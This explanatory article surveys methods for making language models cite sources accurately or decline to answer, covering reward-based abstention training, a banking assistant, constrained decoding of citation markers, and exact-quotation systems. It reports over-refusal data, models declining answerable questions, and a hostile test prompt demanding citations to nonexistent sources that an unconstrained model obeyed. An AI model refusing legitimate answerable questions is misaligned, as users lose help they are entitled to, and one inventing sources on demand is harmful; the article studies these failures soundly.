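Ordinary training gives a model little reason to refuse because, on OpenAI's account, it rewards confident answers over hedging. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, changed those rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For short answers, the scores were:

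- 1 for a response that matches the reference answer
- 0.1 for a refusal
- 0 for a wrong answer
- −0.2 for a response in the wrong format

Suppose a question has an answer and the model would get it right with probability p. Answering then earns an average reward of p and refusing earns 0.1, so refusing is better only if p is below 10%. Raising the reward for refusing to 0.5 would move the threshold to 50%. The reward for refusing thus sets the intended balance between wrong answers and unnecessary refusals, although the model still has to estimate p from what it has learned.

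The training data also included maths problems, a quarter of which were unanswerable by design. After training with one version of the method, the small model Qwen3-4B recognised 74.2% of a set of unanswerable maths problems, up from 5.5%. On a set of trivia questions without documents, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. It also declined most of the much harder SimpleQA questions, which was sensible because it had known almost none of the answers. Its wrong answers there fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%.

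Wang and colleagues noticed that models learn caution quickly. During training of a second model, MiMo-7B, wrong trivia answers fell mostly within the first 40 steps, before accuracy had risen much. Refusing is a single behaviour that works for every unfamiliar question, while each correct answer requires a separate fact.

For long answers based on a supplied document, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses with no unsupported claim rose from 47.1% to 79.4%. But the average number of claims per response fell from 8.5 to 4.2, and a refusal, which makes no claims, counted as correct, so some of the improvement comes from the model saying less. That suits a "cite or refuse" rule as long as the model doesn't leave out information the user could have gotten from the document.

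Muhamed and colleagues found smaller benefits from a less specific method. In the OLMo 2 family of open models, training on preferences between pairs of responses improved refusal accuracy over training on example responses alone at every size they tested. The improvement was more than threefold at 7 billion parameters, but the largest model reached only 19.3%.

It is unclear whether training models to reason step by step improves refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the models they derive from. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer did not reflect. In RefusalBench, giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for thinking raised its refusal accuracy by less than one point. But Miao and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B refused unanswerable cases at a rate 18.1 points higher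 than the standard version. The three tests used different models and questions, so advice to use a reasoning model for better refusals is not yet reliable.

### A banking assistant that learned to say "I don't know"

In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) describe a model they trained and deployed to answer bank customers' questions about topics such as penalties for repaying a mortgage early. The system retrieves passages, and the model has to cite them or decline to answer. The researchers built the product they evaluate. Most of them work at Backbase, a banking software company, and the others include people who did the work at Kasisto, another such company.

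They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on 98,648 examples in two stages. The first stage used public and synthetic data to teach the model to answer with citations. The second used more realistic banking questions, including 17,795 where the retrieved passages were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. For these, the model was trained to reply "I don't know".

Katerenchuk and colleagues tried shares of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30% and settled on 22%. With too few, the model kept answering without evidence, and above 26% it refused too many questions it could have answered. The 22% figure matches the ratio of unanswerable examples to the others, but unanswerable examples make up 18% of the total and 46% of the second stage.

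For the main test they used 258 questions from three financial institutions. Each came with five passages, and some questions were unanswerable.

| Model | "I don't know" rate | Answer quality (1–10) | Citation quality (0–100) | F1 on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 4.3% | 5.70 | 80.2 | 0.964 |
| FinRAG-12B | 12.0% | 6.21 | 73.1 | 0.936 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 5.72 | 70.8 | 0.900 |

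F1 combines the share of answers that are correct with the share of answerable questions that get an answer. Training roughly tripled the refusal rate and improved the answers, but citation quality fell by 7.1 points. Katerenchuk and colleagues say this is because the untrained model cites many passages, relevant or not, while theirs cites selectively. Measuring citation precision as in ALCE would have tested this explanation. Their score instead averages five ratings by GPT-4.1, one of which is for the general quality of the answer. GPT-4.1 also judged its own answers in this comparison.

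They call the base model's 4.3% unsafe, GPT-4.1's 20.2% over-refusal and their own 12.0% calibrated. A refusal rate can't establish any of this without the share of unanswerable questions, which they do not give. A side experiment with different mixtures of training data allows a rough estimate. Converted into counts out of 258, its results are:

| Training data | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
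| External data only | 1 | 0 |
| Internal data only | 45 | 24 |
| Everything at once | 120 | 47 |
| Two stages | 34 | 19 |

If a refusal counted as correct only when the question was unanswerable, the test must contain at least 47 unanswerable questions, or 18%. The two-stage version refused 19 of them, so it answered at least 28 without sufficient evidence. It also refused 15 answerable questions. The final model in the main test refused 31 questions, so even if all those refusals were correct, it answered at least 16 unanswerable questions. GPT-4.1 refused 52, which is close to the minimum number of unanswerable questions. Its overall refusal rate is therefore not evidence of over-refusal, although its lower F1 suggests that it refused some answerable questions.

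The table also shows that training order matters. Training the model on the examples in two stages worked, but training it on the same examples all at once made it refuse almost half of all questions and lowered answer quality to 3.28 out of 10.

Katerenchuk and colleagues used the same prompt in training and deployment. It requires at least one citation in every answer and tells the model to say "I don't know" if none of the sources are relevant. Taken literally, the prompt doesn't cover the common case where the sources are relevant but insufficient, although the training examples do. Because the prompt was always present, the results don't show whether the model would keep refusing without it. A developer who rewords or drops the prompt after training would have to measure both errors again.

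More than 40 financial institutions use the model. Katerenchuk and colleagues compared it with the older model at one large American credit union, using 3,297 customer questions sampled over seven months in 2025. Both models used the same retrieval system and documents. The share of questions resolved without a human agent rose from 77.4% with the older model to 84.5% with the newer one. Customer satisfaction rose from 59.5% to 62.9%, but that difference could be due to chance.

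This is good evidence that the new model serves customers better than the old one, but the comparison leaves out untrained Gemma and GPT-4.1, so we can't tell how much the refusal training contributed. It also doesn't measure missed refusals. A customer who gets a confident invented answer about a mortgage penalty has no reason to ask for a human agent, so the question may well count as resolved.

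## Can a system make an invented source impossible?

Constrained decoding, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero while the model writes, can make an invented source impossible. If the system supplied three documents, the marker [7] cannot appear in the answer. The technique does not ensure that the model chooses the right document among the three.

### The grammar, the mask and the new probabilities

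The developer starts with a grammar, a set of rules describing every permitted output. Suppose that the help desk's search returns the employee handbook as [1], a travel policy as [2] and the parking rules as [3]. A very small grammar for answers would then be:

- An answer is one or more sentences.
- A sentence is some text, then a citation, then a full stop.
- A citation is [1], [2] or [3].

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the loop that enforces such rules, which needs no change to the model or the prompt:

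1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as it always does.
2. A separate program takes the text so far and tests each token in turn to see whether the text would still obey the rules with that token added.
3. The program returns a mask, which is a list with a 1 for every token that passed and a 0 for every token that failed.
4. The software sets the probability of each failed token to zero and draws the next token from those that remain.

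The test in step 2 has to account for possible continuations, because it may be applied to a partly written citation. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that unfinished text passes if some continuation would turn it into a permitted output. With three sources, "[1" passes because a closing bracket completes it, and "[7" fails because no continuation can.

After masking, the remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software rescales them, which is called renormalisation. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of a token s as

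P_C(s) = P(s) / Z if the rules allow s, and 0 if they don't

where Z is the sum of P over all allowed tokens. Z must be above zero, or there is no token left to draw.

In this example, the model has written a sentence and reached the place for its citation. We treat each marker as one token to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Marker | Model's probability | Mask | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
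| [7] | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| [1] | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| [2] | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 |
| [3] | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 |

Here Z is 0.20, so rescaling multiplies each surviving probability by five. The ratios between them don't change, so [1] is still twice as probable as [2], as it was before masking. The mask therefore adds no information about which document supports the sentence.

### An obvious error becomes a valid pointer

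If the sentence reads "You may work remotely up to three days a week", only the handbook supports it. The developer could mask, do nothing, or let the model write freely and then block any answer whose identifier isn't on the list:

| Outcome | No mask | No mask, but code looks up the identifier | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right source | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | 10% | 10% | 50% |
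| Invented source reaches the employee | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Code blocks the answer | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The mask makes both a correct citation and a citation to the wrong document five times as likely. An employee can see that [7] is wrong because the list of sources ends at 3, but has to open the parking rules to find out that [3] is wrong.

The mask looks worse if the sentence is "The company pays for home internet", which none of the three documents supports. With the mask, every answer then cites a real document for a false claim, whereas the lookup would have blocked 80% of the answers.

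A low Z is a warning. A Z of 0.20 means the model put 80% of its probability on output the rules forbid. A developer who runs the model locally can record Z at each citation and send the low cases for review, but would need to test how well this separates bad citations from good ones. If a hosted service returns only the finished text, the developer can't see Z.

### Permitting "no source"

Nguyen and colleagues treat a constraint as sound if the correct answer satisfies it. For the sentence about home internet, the correct entry at the citation slot is "no source". A grammar with only three markers forbids that entry, so it is unsound for this sentence even though it works for the sentence about remote days. (Nagy and colleagues use the word differently. For them, decoding is sound if every output obeys the rules, whether or not the rules are good ones.)

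The developer can fix the grammar by adding a fourth marker, [none]. Suppose the model now gives [none] a probability of 0.20 and [7] only 0.60, with the other markers as before. Z rises to 0.40, and after masking, [none] has a probability of 0.50, [1] has 0.25, and [2] and [3] have 0.125 each. The system would then choose correctly half the time instead of never.

Permitting [none] in the grammar doesn't make it likely, however. If the prompt never mentions [none], the model may give it a probability of only 0.01 and give [7] 0.79. Masking [7] then raises [none] to just under 5%, because rescaling divides the probability taken from [7] among the permitted markers in proportion to what each already had. The prompt or the training therefore also has to make the model choose [none] when it should.

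Models may also choose an extra option too readily, as they did in the logic test by Ling and colleagues, so a developer who adds [none] should check for new over-refusals. The application also needs a rule for what to do when the model chooses [none], such as deleting the sentence. Otherwise the claim about home internet reaches the employee without a citation.

### citeformer's three tiers

citeformer, an open-source Python library by Blaise Albis-Burdige, applies the technique to citations. For each request it counts the supplied sources and builds a grammar whose citation rule lists only the numbers from 1 to that count. If the count is zero, the function that builds the grammar stops with an error, which an application could turn into a refusal. Ordinary code then prints the reference list from stored details of each source. The model never writes a title or an author's name, so it cannot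 invent one in the reference list, although code will faithfully print any mistake in the stored details.

The library works with models in three kinds of setting, which citeformer's *Guarantees* sets out as tiers:

| Tier | Who enforces the limit | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | citeformer's grammar, in the developer's own process | The model writing a source number outside the list |
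| Strict schema at a provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Mistral | The provider, which receives a schema for the response | A returned response with a source number outside the list |
| The provider's own citation function (Anthropic) | The provider, with nothing added by citeformer | A returned citation to a document that the developer didn't supply |

*Guarantees* describes the second tier as a check on finished responses, in which the provider's validator rejects any that break the schema. citeformer's *Architecture* revises this, stating that since late 2025 the strict modes of all modern providers have masked tokens while the model writes, as a local grammar does. If so, a provider's strict mode and a local grammar differ only in whose computer runs the mask. This is an outside developer's description of closed systems, but Anthropic confirms it for its own models in *Structured outputs*,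 which attributes schema compliance to constrained decoding.

The tiers are equivalent for an application that only needs valid pointers, but they differ in what a developer can inspect. A developer running a local model can read the grammar and see how the mask is applied, while one using a hosted model has to trust the provider's description and test the output.

No tier checks whether the cited document supports the sentence, or whether the document is correct. If the search returns irrelevant passages and the grammar requires a citation, the model has to cite one of them. citeformer includes a separate entailment check, but this check runs after the model has finished, and it produces a report.

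In Albis-Burdige's own tests, the constrained model never invented a source, even when the prompt demanded citations to [7] and [8] and only six sources existed. The unconstrained model complied with that prompt every time. Another test ran four kinds of prompt on two models with five random seeds each, which makes 40 runs, but the project page also lists it as 24 runs, so the exact count is unclear. The count matters little because the grammar rules out invented sources, and the tests are useful mainly for checking the code for bugs. Albis-Burdige tested the OpenAI and Anthropic connections against the live services, but those for Google's Gemini and Mistral only against a simulated one.

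### What happens when every sentence must cite

citeformer lets the developer choose where the grammar demands a citation: after every sentence, only after quoted text, or nowhere. In the loosest setting, citations can't point to invented sources, but the model can make any claim it likes without one. The setting that requires a citation after every sentence closes this gap and creates others.

The most serious problem concerns refusal. "The documents do not cover home internet" is a sentence, so the grammar forces it to end with [1], [2] or [3], which gives an honest refusal a false citation. A better grammar for "cite or refuse" would permit either a fixed refusal without a citation or sentences that each have one. The model would choose between them with its first token, and that choice would still depend on its own judgement of the evidence.

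citeformer's *ADR-007* (2026), a record of a design decision, describes a second problem. The grammar required a citation before the end of each sentence, but a very small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, never ended its sentence. It reached its limit of 200 tokens without citing anything or violating the grammar. citeformer's *ADR-009* (2026) solves this by capping the text of a sentence at 240 characters, after which the mask allows only the opening bracket of a citation.

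The cap cuts off longer sentences mid-clause. Albis-Burdige estimates that 95% of the sentences in his test material are about 180 characters or shorter, so this should be rare in plain prose. But a sentence that states a permission first and its condition last could lose the condition, and the shortened claim would still end in a valid citation. Developers can raise the cap, or remove it and accept the risk that a sentence never ends.

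The rule about source numbers excludes nothing correct, but other rules in the grammar do. As printed in both records, the grammar also bars full stops within a sentence, because it uses them to mark where sentences end. Taken literally, this prevents the model from writing "2.5 days" or "9 a.m." in the usual way.

### Identifiers that take several tokens

Masking one token at a time can also distort the choice among real sources. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains this using product names in a shop, and the effect also applies to source numbers.

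Suppose there are twelve sources and the model writes numbers one digit at a time. Without the mask, it would cite [19] with probability 0.54, [12] with 0.06 and [4] with 0.40. Since [19] doesn't exist, the system should ideally cite [4] in most cases, because it is almost seven times as likely as [12]. At the first digit, however, the mask allows both "1" and "4", and the model picks "1" with probability 0.60. The mask then forbids the 9, and the only continuation left is "2". All of the probability of [19] therefore goes to [12], and the system cites [12] 60% of the time and [4] only 40%.

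Ye and colleagues correct this by sampling more than once. Their method generates an output under the mask, multiplies the values of Z from each step, and keeps the output with a probability equal to the product. For [12], Z is 1 at the first digit and 0.10 at the second, so the method keeps one in ten. It keeps [4] every time. The kept answers have the right ratio, 0.06 to 0.40, and each citation takes about two attempts. That number rises as the model puts more of its probability on forbidden outputs, reaching an average of five attempts at 80%.

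The correction beat ordinary masking on all 20 datasets, in tests that included choosing documents from a collection of almost six million. A help desk that supplies a dozen passages can simply label each one with a single letter. The model then makes nearly the whole choice in one step, so little distortion remains.

### Do constraints make answers worse?

Developers have worried that constrained decoding makes models less accurate, and some early evidence supported this. As Nguyen and colleagues recount, Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reasoned worse in JSON, a common format for structured data, than in free text. But such comparisons usually change both the format the prompt asks for and whether the software masks tokens at once.

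*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking. It tested ten models with four formats on reasoning and writing tasks. For most open models, asking for structured output lowered accuracy with or without masking, and masking added little to the loss. Most of the loss remained even with worked examples and descriptions of the schema. Letting the model reason freely and format the result afterwards recovered most of it. Recent closed models lost little accuracy. The effect may also be less general than these results suggest. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

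Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the format fixed and switched only the mask. They also give a reason to expect no harm. If Y* is the correct answer and the constraint is sound, then for a given piece of reasoning

P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Z_T)

where the Zs are the values along the tokens of the correct answer. None of them exceeds 1, so the correct answer becomes more likely or stays as it was. In the example with three sources, the probability of the right citation rose from 0.10 to 0.50 for this reason. The formula measures only how often the answer is correct, though. It counts [7] and [3] as equally wrong, and so ignores that an invented source is easier to catch.

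The experimental results are consistent with the formula. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint allowed only four-letter answers. With plain-text answers, six Qwen models gained between 2.8 and 5.8 percentage points. The largest gain from such a rule in any test was 17.4%. A rule that allows only supplied source numbers also uses known facts about the right answer to exclude wrong ones. But Nguyen and colleagues tested open models of at most 32 billion parameters, mainly on letter puzzles and mathematics, so the size of the benefit for citations is unknown.

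Constraints can lower a model's performance when they exclude correct answers. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a constraint meant to keep models from writing TypeScript programs with type errors. The constraint didn't support several legitimate features of the language, such as using a function before defining it. When a model's most likely continuation relied on such a feature, the constraint pushed the model into writing unusual code, and the model often ran out of time or tokens. Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

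Biagiola and colleagues varied how much of the permitted language a syntax constraint covered. With full coverage, constrained decoding beat unconstrained decoding by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When the constraint left out some of the permitted language, correctness fell by as much as 97%. In a citation system, the list of source numbers is easy to get exactly right, so the danger is in the grammar's other rules, such as a length cap, a ban on full stops, or a compulsory citation where no source fits.

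The findings favour a grammar that restricts only the citation markers and leaves the rest of the answer as ordinary prose, at least for open models. If an application needs JSON, the model can reason first and fill in the schema afterwards. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes a weakness in masking for models that reason first. The software switches the mask on when the model writes the marker that ends its reasoning. If the model runs out of tokens before then, the answer is empty. If it skips the reasoning, software that waits for that marker leaves the whole answer unconstrained, unless the developer has provided for that case. A developer who relies on masking therefore has to test that it starts.

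Constraints can enforce more than the form of a text. Nagy and colleagues' system can restrict a model to programs that pass a type check, or to programs equivalent to a given one under a set of rewriting rules, because those properties have exact definitions that code can test. No comparable definition exists for whether the handbook supports a sentence about home internet, so a mask can't enforce support.

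### Anthropic's citation function

A developer using a hosted model may not need to write a grammar, because the provider may offer built-in citations. In Anthropic's Citations, as the first section described, a parser turns the model's references into locations and quotations.

Anthropic splits plain text and PDF files into sentences but doesn't split blocks that the developer has already divided. For plain text, the smallest unit the model can cite is therefore a sentence, and it can cite consecutive sentences as one passage. A citation to line 1 of the handbook includes the words "up to", but it can still omit a condition in line 2.

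The response comes in pieces, each with its own list of citations. In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The words "the grass is green" in the answer are returned with a pointer to characters 0 to 20 of document 0 and a copy of the text there. PDF citations give page numbers instead of character positions. Images and scanned PDFs without extractable text can't be cited.

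Developers can attach a title and background notes to each document, which the model reads but cannot cite. If the notes include the fact that the handbook expired in March, the model can use that fact in its answer but cannot cite the notes for it. A developer who wants the fact cited has to put it in the document itself.

The current documentation no longer includes the guarantee of valid pointers found in earlier versions, but in a worked example, Anthropic still promises that the function won't return citations to documents or locations that the developer didn't supply. The promise doesn't specify how the service handles a reference by the model to a sentence that doesn't exist. If the parser discards the reference, the claim presumably arrives without a citation. An application should therefore check for uncited claims even when every pointer it receives is valid.

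Gaps also appear when a prompt asks for only JSON. Anthropic warns that the response may contain few citations or none, and because the request still succeeds, an application that checks only for errors won't detect the problem. Anthropic advises developers to request one line per field, such as "remote_days: three", and to build the JSON in their own code. That code should also check that each field has a value and a citation. A developer could instead use Anthropic's structured outputs and put source numbers in the schema. This restricts the numbers to a list but loses the automatic copying of quotations.

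The documentation for Citations contains no rule about refusing, so the developer has to supply one. Anthropic's older, prompt-based method includes one. The model must first list relevant quotations, write "No relevant quotes" if there are none, and say so if the document can't answer the question. Anthropic now recommends Citations over this prompt, but developers who switch should keep those instructions.

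The sample answer for the older method shows how easily coverage fails. The question is whether the company Matterport is doing well. Three sentences about revenue, profit and customer retention each have a citation, but the last sentence, which answers the question by concluding that the company is doing relatively well, does not. The conclusion draws on those three sentences, so a reader can work out its basis, but a rule that every claim needs a citation would flag it.

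Evidence on how much the built-in function helps comes from Anthropic and its customers. Anthropic (2025) reported that the function beat most custom implementations in internal tests, improving recall by up to 15%. Endex, which makes software for financial firms, said that the function had cut invented sources and formatting problems from 10% to 0% and had increased references per response by 20%. One would expect 0% from a parser that returns only valid pointers. The announcement gives no test set for Endex's figures and doesn't separate invented sources from bad formatting, so the figures don't show how much of the 10% was invention. They also don't show whether the additional references supported their claims.

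### Filter, training or hidden instruction

A function that returns only valid citations may rely on a filter, a model trained to cite, instructions that the provider adds to the prompt, or a mixture of these, but only the filter can guarantee that the citations are valid.

Anthropic's Citations combines prompting with filtering. Its documentation attributes a slight increase in input tokens partly to "system prompt additions", so the service does give the model instructions that the developer didn't write. The documentation doesn't include their wording. The parser then filters the model's references. Anthropic's announcement mentions training only in general terms, and doesn't specify whether the models were trained on this citation format or whether a mask also limits the references during generation.

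Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their cloud platforms, and Anthropic lists Citations as available on each, so customers there get the same function with the same gaps. For Google's own Gemini models, citeformer uses a schema. It can also reach Cohere's models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. citeformer sets OpenRouter to skip any provider that doesn't enforce strict schemas, because otherwise a request could go to one that treats the schema as optional, and the guarantee would be lost without warning.

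| Setting | What limits the sources | Kind of mechanism | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model with citeformer | A mask in the developer's process | Filter during writing | Nothing about the mask, since the code is public |
| Strict schema at OpenAI, Google or Mistral | A mask at the provider, by citeformer's account | Filter during writing | How each provider builds and applies it |
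| Claude with structured outputs | A mask, according to Anthropic | Filter during writing | How Anthropic applies it |
| Claude with Citations, from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | A parser that returns only valid locations | Hidden instruction, then a filter | The instruction's wording, any specific training or mask, and the fate of bad references |
| OpenAI's citation markers in a prompt | Nothing, unless the developer looks up each identifier | Visible instruction, helped by training | How often the model invents identifiers |

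Developers can probe a closed function by repeating citeformer's hostile test, which supplies three documents and demands a citation to the seventh. If [7] comes back, there is no filter. A single trial without a [7] proves little, because a well-trained model may have declined on its own. If [7] never appears over many trials, claims with no citation suggest a parser that discards bad references, while claims that cite an unrelated document suggest a mask.

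## Can a system guarantee that its quotations are exact?

A system can guarantee that a quotation matches the text it holds, and developers have built this guarantee in three ways. In one design, the model writes the quotation, but the software restricts it to words that occur in the documents. In another, the model identifies a passage and code copies it into the answer. The strictest design builds the whole answer from extracted passages, so the user reads nothing that a model wrote. In all three, a model chooses what to quote and can choose badly.

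### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained to quote evidence for its answers. The system passes the question to Google Search and shows the model text from the resulting pages. The model then writes a claim in angle brackets, a document title in round brackets and a quotation in square brackets, separated by percent signs. For the help desk, the three parts might be "Three days a week", "Employee handbook" and line 1. Inside the square brackets, the software lets the model write only text that continues an exact quotation from the named document.

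Because the model writes from left to right, the probability of an answer splits into two parts:

P(claim, quotation | question, documents) = P(claim | question, documents) × P(quotation | claim, question, documents)

The model therefore produces a claim before it chooses a quotation. If the claim is wrong, the constraint still makes the model quote real text. The method does not ensure that the quotation reflects why the model made the claim.

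Without the constraint, the model produced perfect quotations only about 75% of the time, even after a short round of training on answers that human raters had approved. Because the constraint was a prototype, the researchers also penalised misquoted text and wrong titles in later training.

Paid raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to establish it. The best versions of the system passed both tests on 80% of 115 questions that people had typed into Google, and on 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. An earlier version, which had worked examples in its prompt but no training, passed on 20.7% of the Reddit questions, although it wrote its quotations under the same constraint. The pass rate was 42.1% when a program instead quoted the source sentences that overlapped most with the untrained model's answer.

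GopherCite could also decline to answer. A separate model, trained to predict the raters' preferences, scored each answer, and the system replaced any answer below a fixed score with "I don't know". When it declined the third of questions whose answers scored lowest, the pass rate among the rest rose to 90% on the Google questions and 80% on the Reddit ones.

The system also loses good answers when it declines questions. If it answers all 115 Google questions, about 92 answers are good and 23 are bad. If it attempts only 70% of them, about 72 are good and 8 are bad, so it loses 20 good answers to avoid 15 bad ones. The trade is better on the harder Reddit questions, where it loses about 13 good answers to avoid 23 bad ones.

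Menick and colleagues warn that a supported claim can still be false. They tested their system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Requiring a quotation encourages such errors. The system can't support a truthful answer about Red Bull, for example, if no web page states that the drink doesn't make people grow wings.

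### Switching between free text and quotation

*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) extends constrained quotation to ordinary prose that can contain several quotations. Its method, Constrained Hybrid Decoding, is designed for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow the exact wording of approved manuals.

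The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket, which switches on the constraint. A closing bracket switches it off again. Suppose that the system has supplied the handbook and the finance memo, and treat each word as one token:

| Text so far | What the model may write next |
|---|---|
| You may work remotely | Anything |
| You may work remotely [ | Any word in either document, or a closing bracket |
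| You may work remotely [three | "days" or a closing bracket |
| You may work remotely [three days | "per" (from the handbook), "a" (from the memo) or a closing bracket |
| You may work remotely [three days per | "week" or a closing bracket |
| You may work remotely [three days per week] | Anything |

The software finds the permitted tokens with a suffix tree, an index that shows what follows any sequence in the documents. It masks all other tokens, as a citation grammar does. The model cannot end its answer while a quotation is open. If a quotation reaches the end of a document, the software closes the bracket.

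The rule requires only that at least one document contain the quoted words. A quotation of just "three days" is exact but could come from either document, so a system that also needs a valid pointer must record each quotation's source.

Signé and colleagues tested three small open models, and compared the method with one that uses the same brackets without a constraint. These are averages over four question sets:

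| Model | Exact quotations, unconstrained | Exact quotations, constrained | Quotation matches the reference answer, unconstrained | Quotation matches the reference answer, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 100.0% | 20.1% | 21.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.9% | 98.5% | 24.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.1% | 100.0% | 32.8% | 32.6% |

The constraint removed nearly all altered quotations but had much less effect on whether the model quoted the right words. The matching scores are low partly because the reference answers in one question set are whole free-form sentences, which a quotation will almost never match. This affects both methods equally, so the comparison is still fair.

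On individual question sets, up to 1.9% of the constrained quotations were not exact. The likely cause is that the model sometimes writes the bracket and the next letter as a single token, such as "[S". The software switches on the constraint only when the bracket is a separate token, so the model writes these quotations without it. A developer can catch inexact quotations by searching the documents for every bracketed string once the answer is complete.

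Even an exact quotation can reverse the meaning of the source. The memo reads, "No employee may work remotely more than three days a week." Because a quotation may start at any word, the system could write, "Yes, an [employee may work remotely more than three days a week]." The bracketed words match the memo exactly. Requiring quotations to begin and end at sentence boundaries would prevent this particular error.

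The constraint also slows answers. On medical questions with documents of about 830 tokens, answers took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with the constraint and 1.6 to 2.5 seconds without it. On aerospace questions, constrained answers took less than a second with one passage and more than four seconds with five, so the delay seems to depend on how much text the software has to index. Automatic measures of fluency changed little.

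The method does not solve the problem of refusal. About a quarter of the aerospace questions had no answer in the passages, and the prompt told the models to write "No answer" for these. The reported accuracy and recall imply that, with five passages, the constrained models still answered about 49% (Qwen), 57% (Llama) and 80% (Mistral-Nemo) of the unanswerable questions. The rates without the constraint were similar. This is expected because the constraint takes effect only after the model has decided to quote, and the documents always contain something to quote. Signé and colleagues call the models' ability to abstain strong, citing F1 scores of about 0.88 or more, but these scores measure how well a system detects answerable questions, and a system that never refused would score 0.86.

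### Letting code copy the passage

A simpler design never passes the quoted words through the model. *Deterministic quoting* (Yeung, April 2024) describes a version built at Invetech, a medical device design company. The developer splits the documents into short passages, gives each a unique reference string, such as its title and section number, and prompts the model to quote whole passages and include the reference string each time.

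Once the model has finished, code extracts each reference string, looks it up in the collection, and replaces the model's quotation with the stored passage. If the model writes "Employees can work from home three days a week" under the reference for the handbook, the employee sees the handbook's actual words. If no passage has a reference string that the model gave, the code treats the quotation as invalid, so the lookup also catches invented sources. The interface shows copied text in a blue box to separate it from the model's prose. Willison (2025) points out in *Anthropic's new Citations API* that Anthropic's Citations function handles the difficult parts of this design for the developer.

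The guarantee depends on careful preparation of the documents. If two editions of the handbook have the same section titles and reference strings, the code may copy an exact passage from the outdated edition. Passage length also matters, because this basic version can only display whole passages. If a passage runs to a page, the employee has to find the relevant sentence in it, and a one-line passage may leave out a condition in the next line. Yeung recommends passages of about a paragraph, with boundaries that make sense to a reader.

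Yeung compared the design with an ordinary retrieval system on 60 cases from a private data set. As expected, the blue boxes contained no invented text. The quoted material was relevant in 92% of cases, versus 90% for the ordinary system, and the answer addressed the question in 88%, versus 83%. Those differences amount to about one and three cases, so they could easily be due to chance. Invented details in the surrounding prose fell from 12% to 2%. Yeung calls the results preliminary, but they illustrate that an exact quotation can still be irrelevant, as it was in about 5 of the 60 cases.

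### Answers made only of extracted passages

The model's prose around the blue box can still contain invented claims. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that removes that prose and answers questions about computational linguistics papers by returning passages from them. The system uses VerbatimRAG, an open-source framework. In an example from *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim*, by the framework's developers, an ordinary system outputs "approximately 58,000 synthetic training samples", whereas VerbatimRAG returns the sentence "We created 60k examples."

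Recski and colleagues converted 114,475 papers from PDF to text and split them along section boundaries into chunks of 500 to 5,000 characters. For each query, the system retrieves the best-matching chunks, and an extractor marks the words to return. Their own extractor, a small model with 150 million parameters, reads the query and a chunk together and only labels each token as evidence or not, so it cannot paraphrase.

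A quotation is exact here if it matches the converted text, in which placeholders replaced figures and some formulas. Software can also alter a quotation when it outputs the text. Signé and colleagues tested a similar extractor that picks the start and end of an answer, and 99.4% of its output matched the documents exactly. The rest differed because turning tokens back into text changed some spacing and punctuation. Copying characters from the stored document avoids these changes.

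To measure how well extractors choose passages, Recski and colleagues annotated 100 query-chunk pairs, five for each of 20 machine-written queries. They marked 78 relevant passages in 47 of the chunks and found nothing worth extracting in the other 53. Precision is the share of extracted words that the annotators marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the extractor found.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
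|---|---|---|---|
| Their trained 150-million-parameter model | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5, prompted | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Small, prompted | 40.4% | 56.0% | 46.9% |
| Mistral Small, prompted to select whole paragraphs | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |
| Provence, an existing tool for removing irrelevant sentences | 27.6% | 45.7% | 34.4% |

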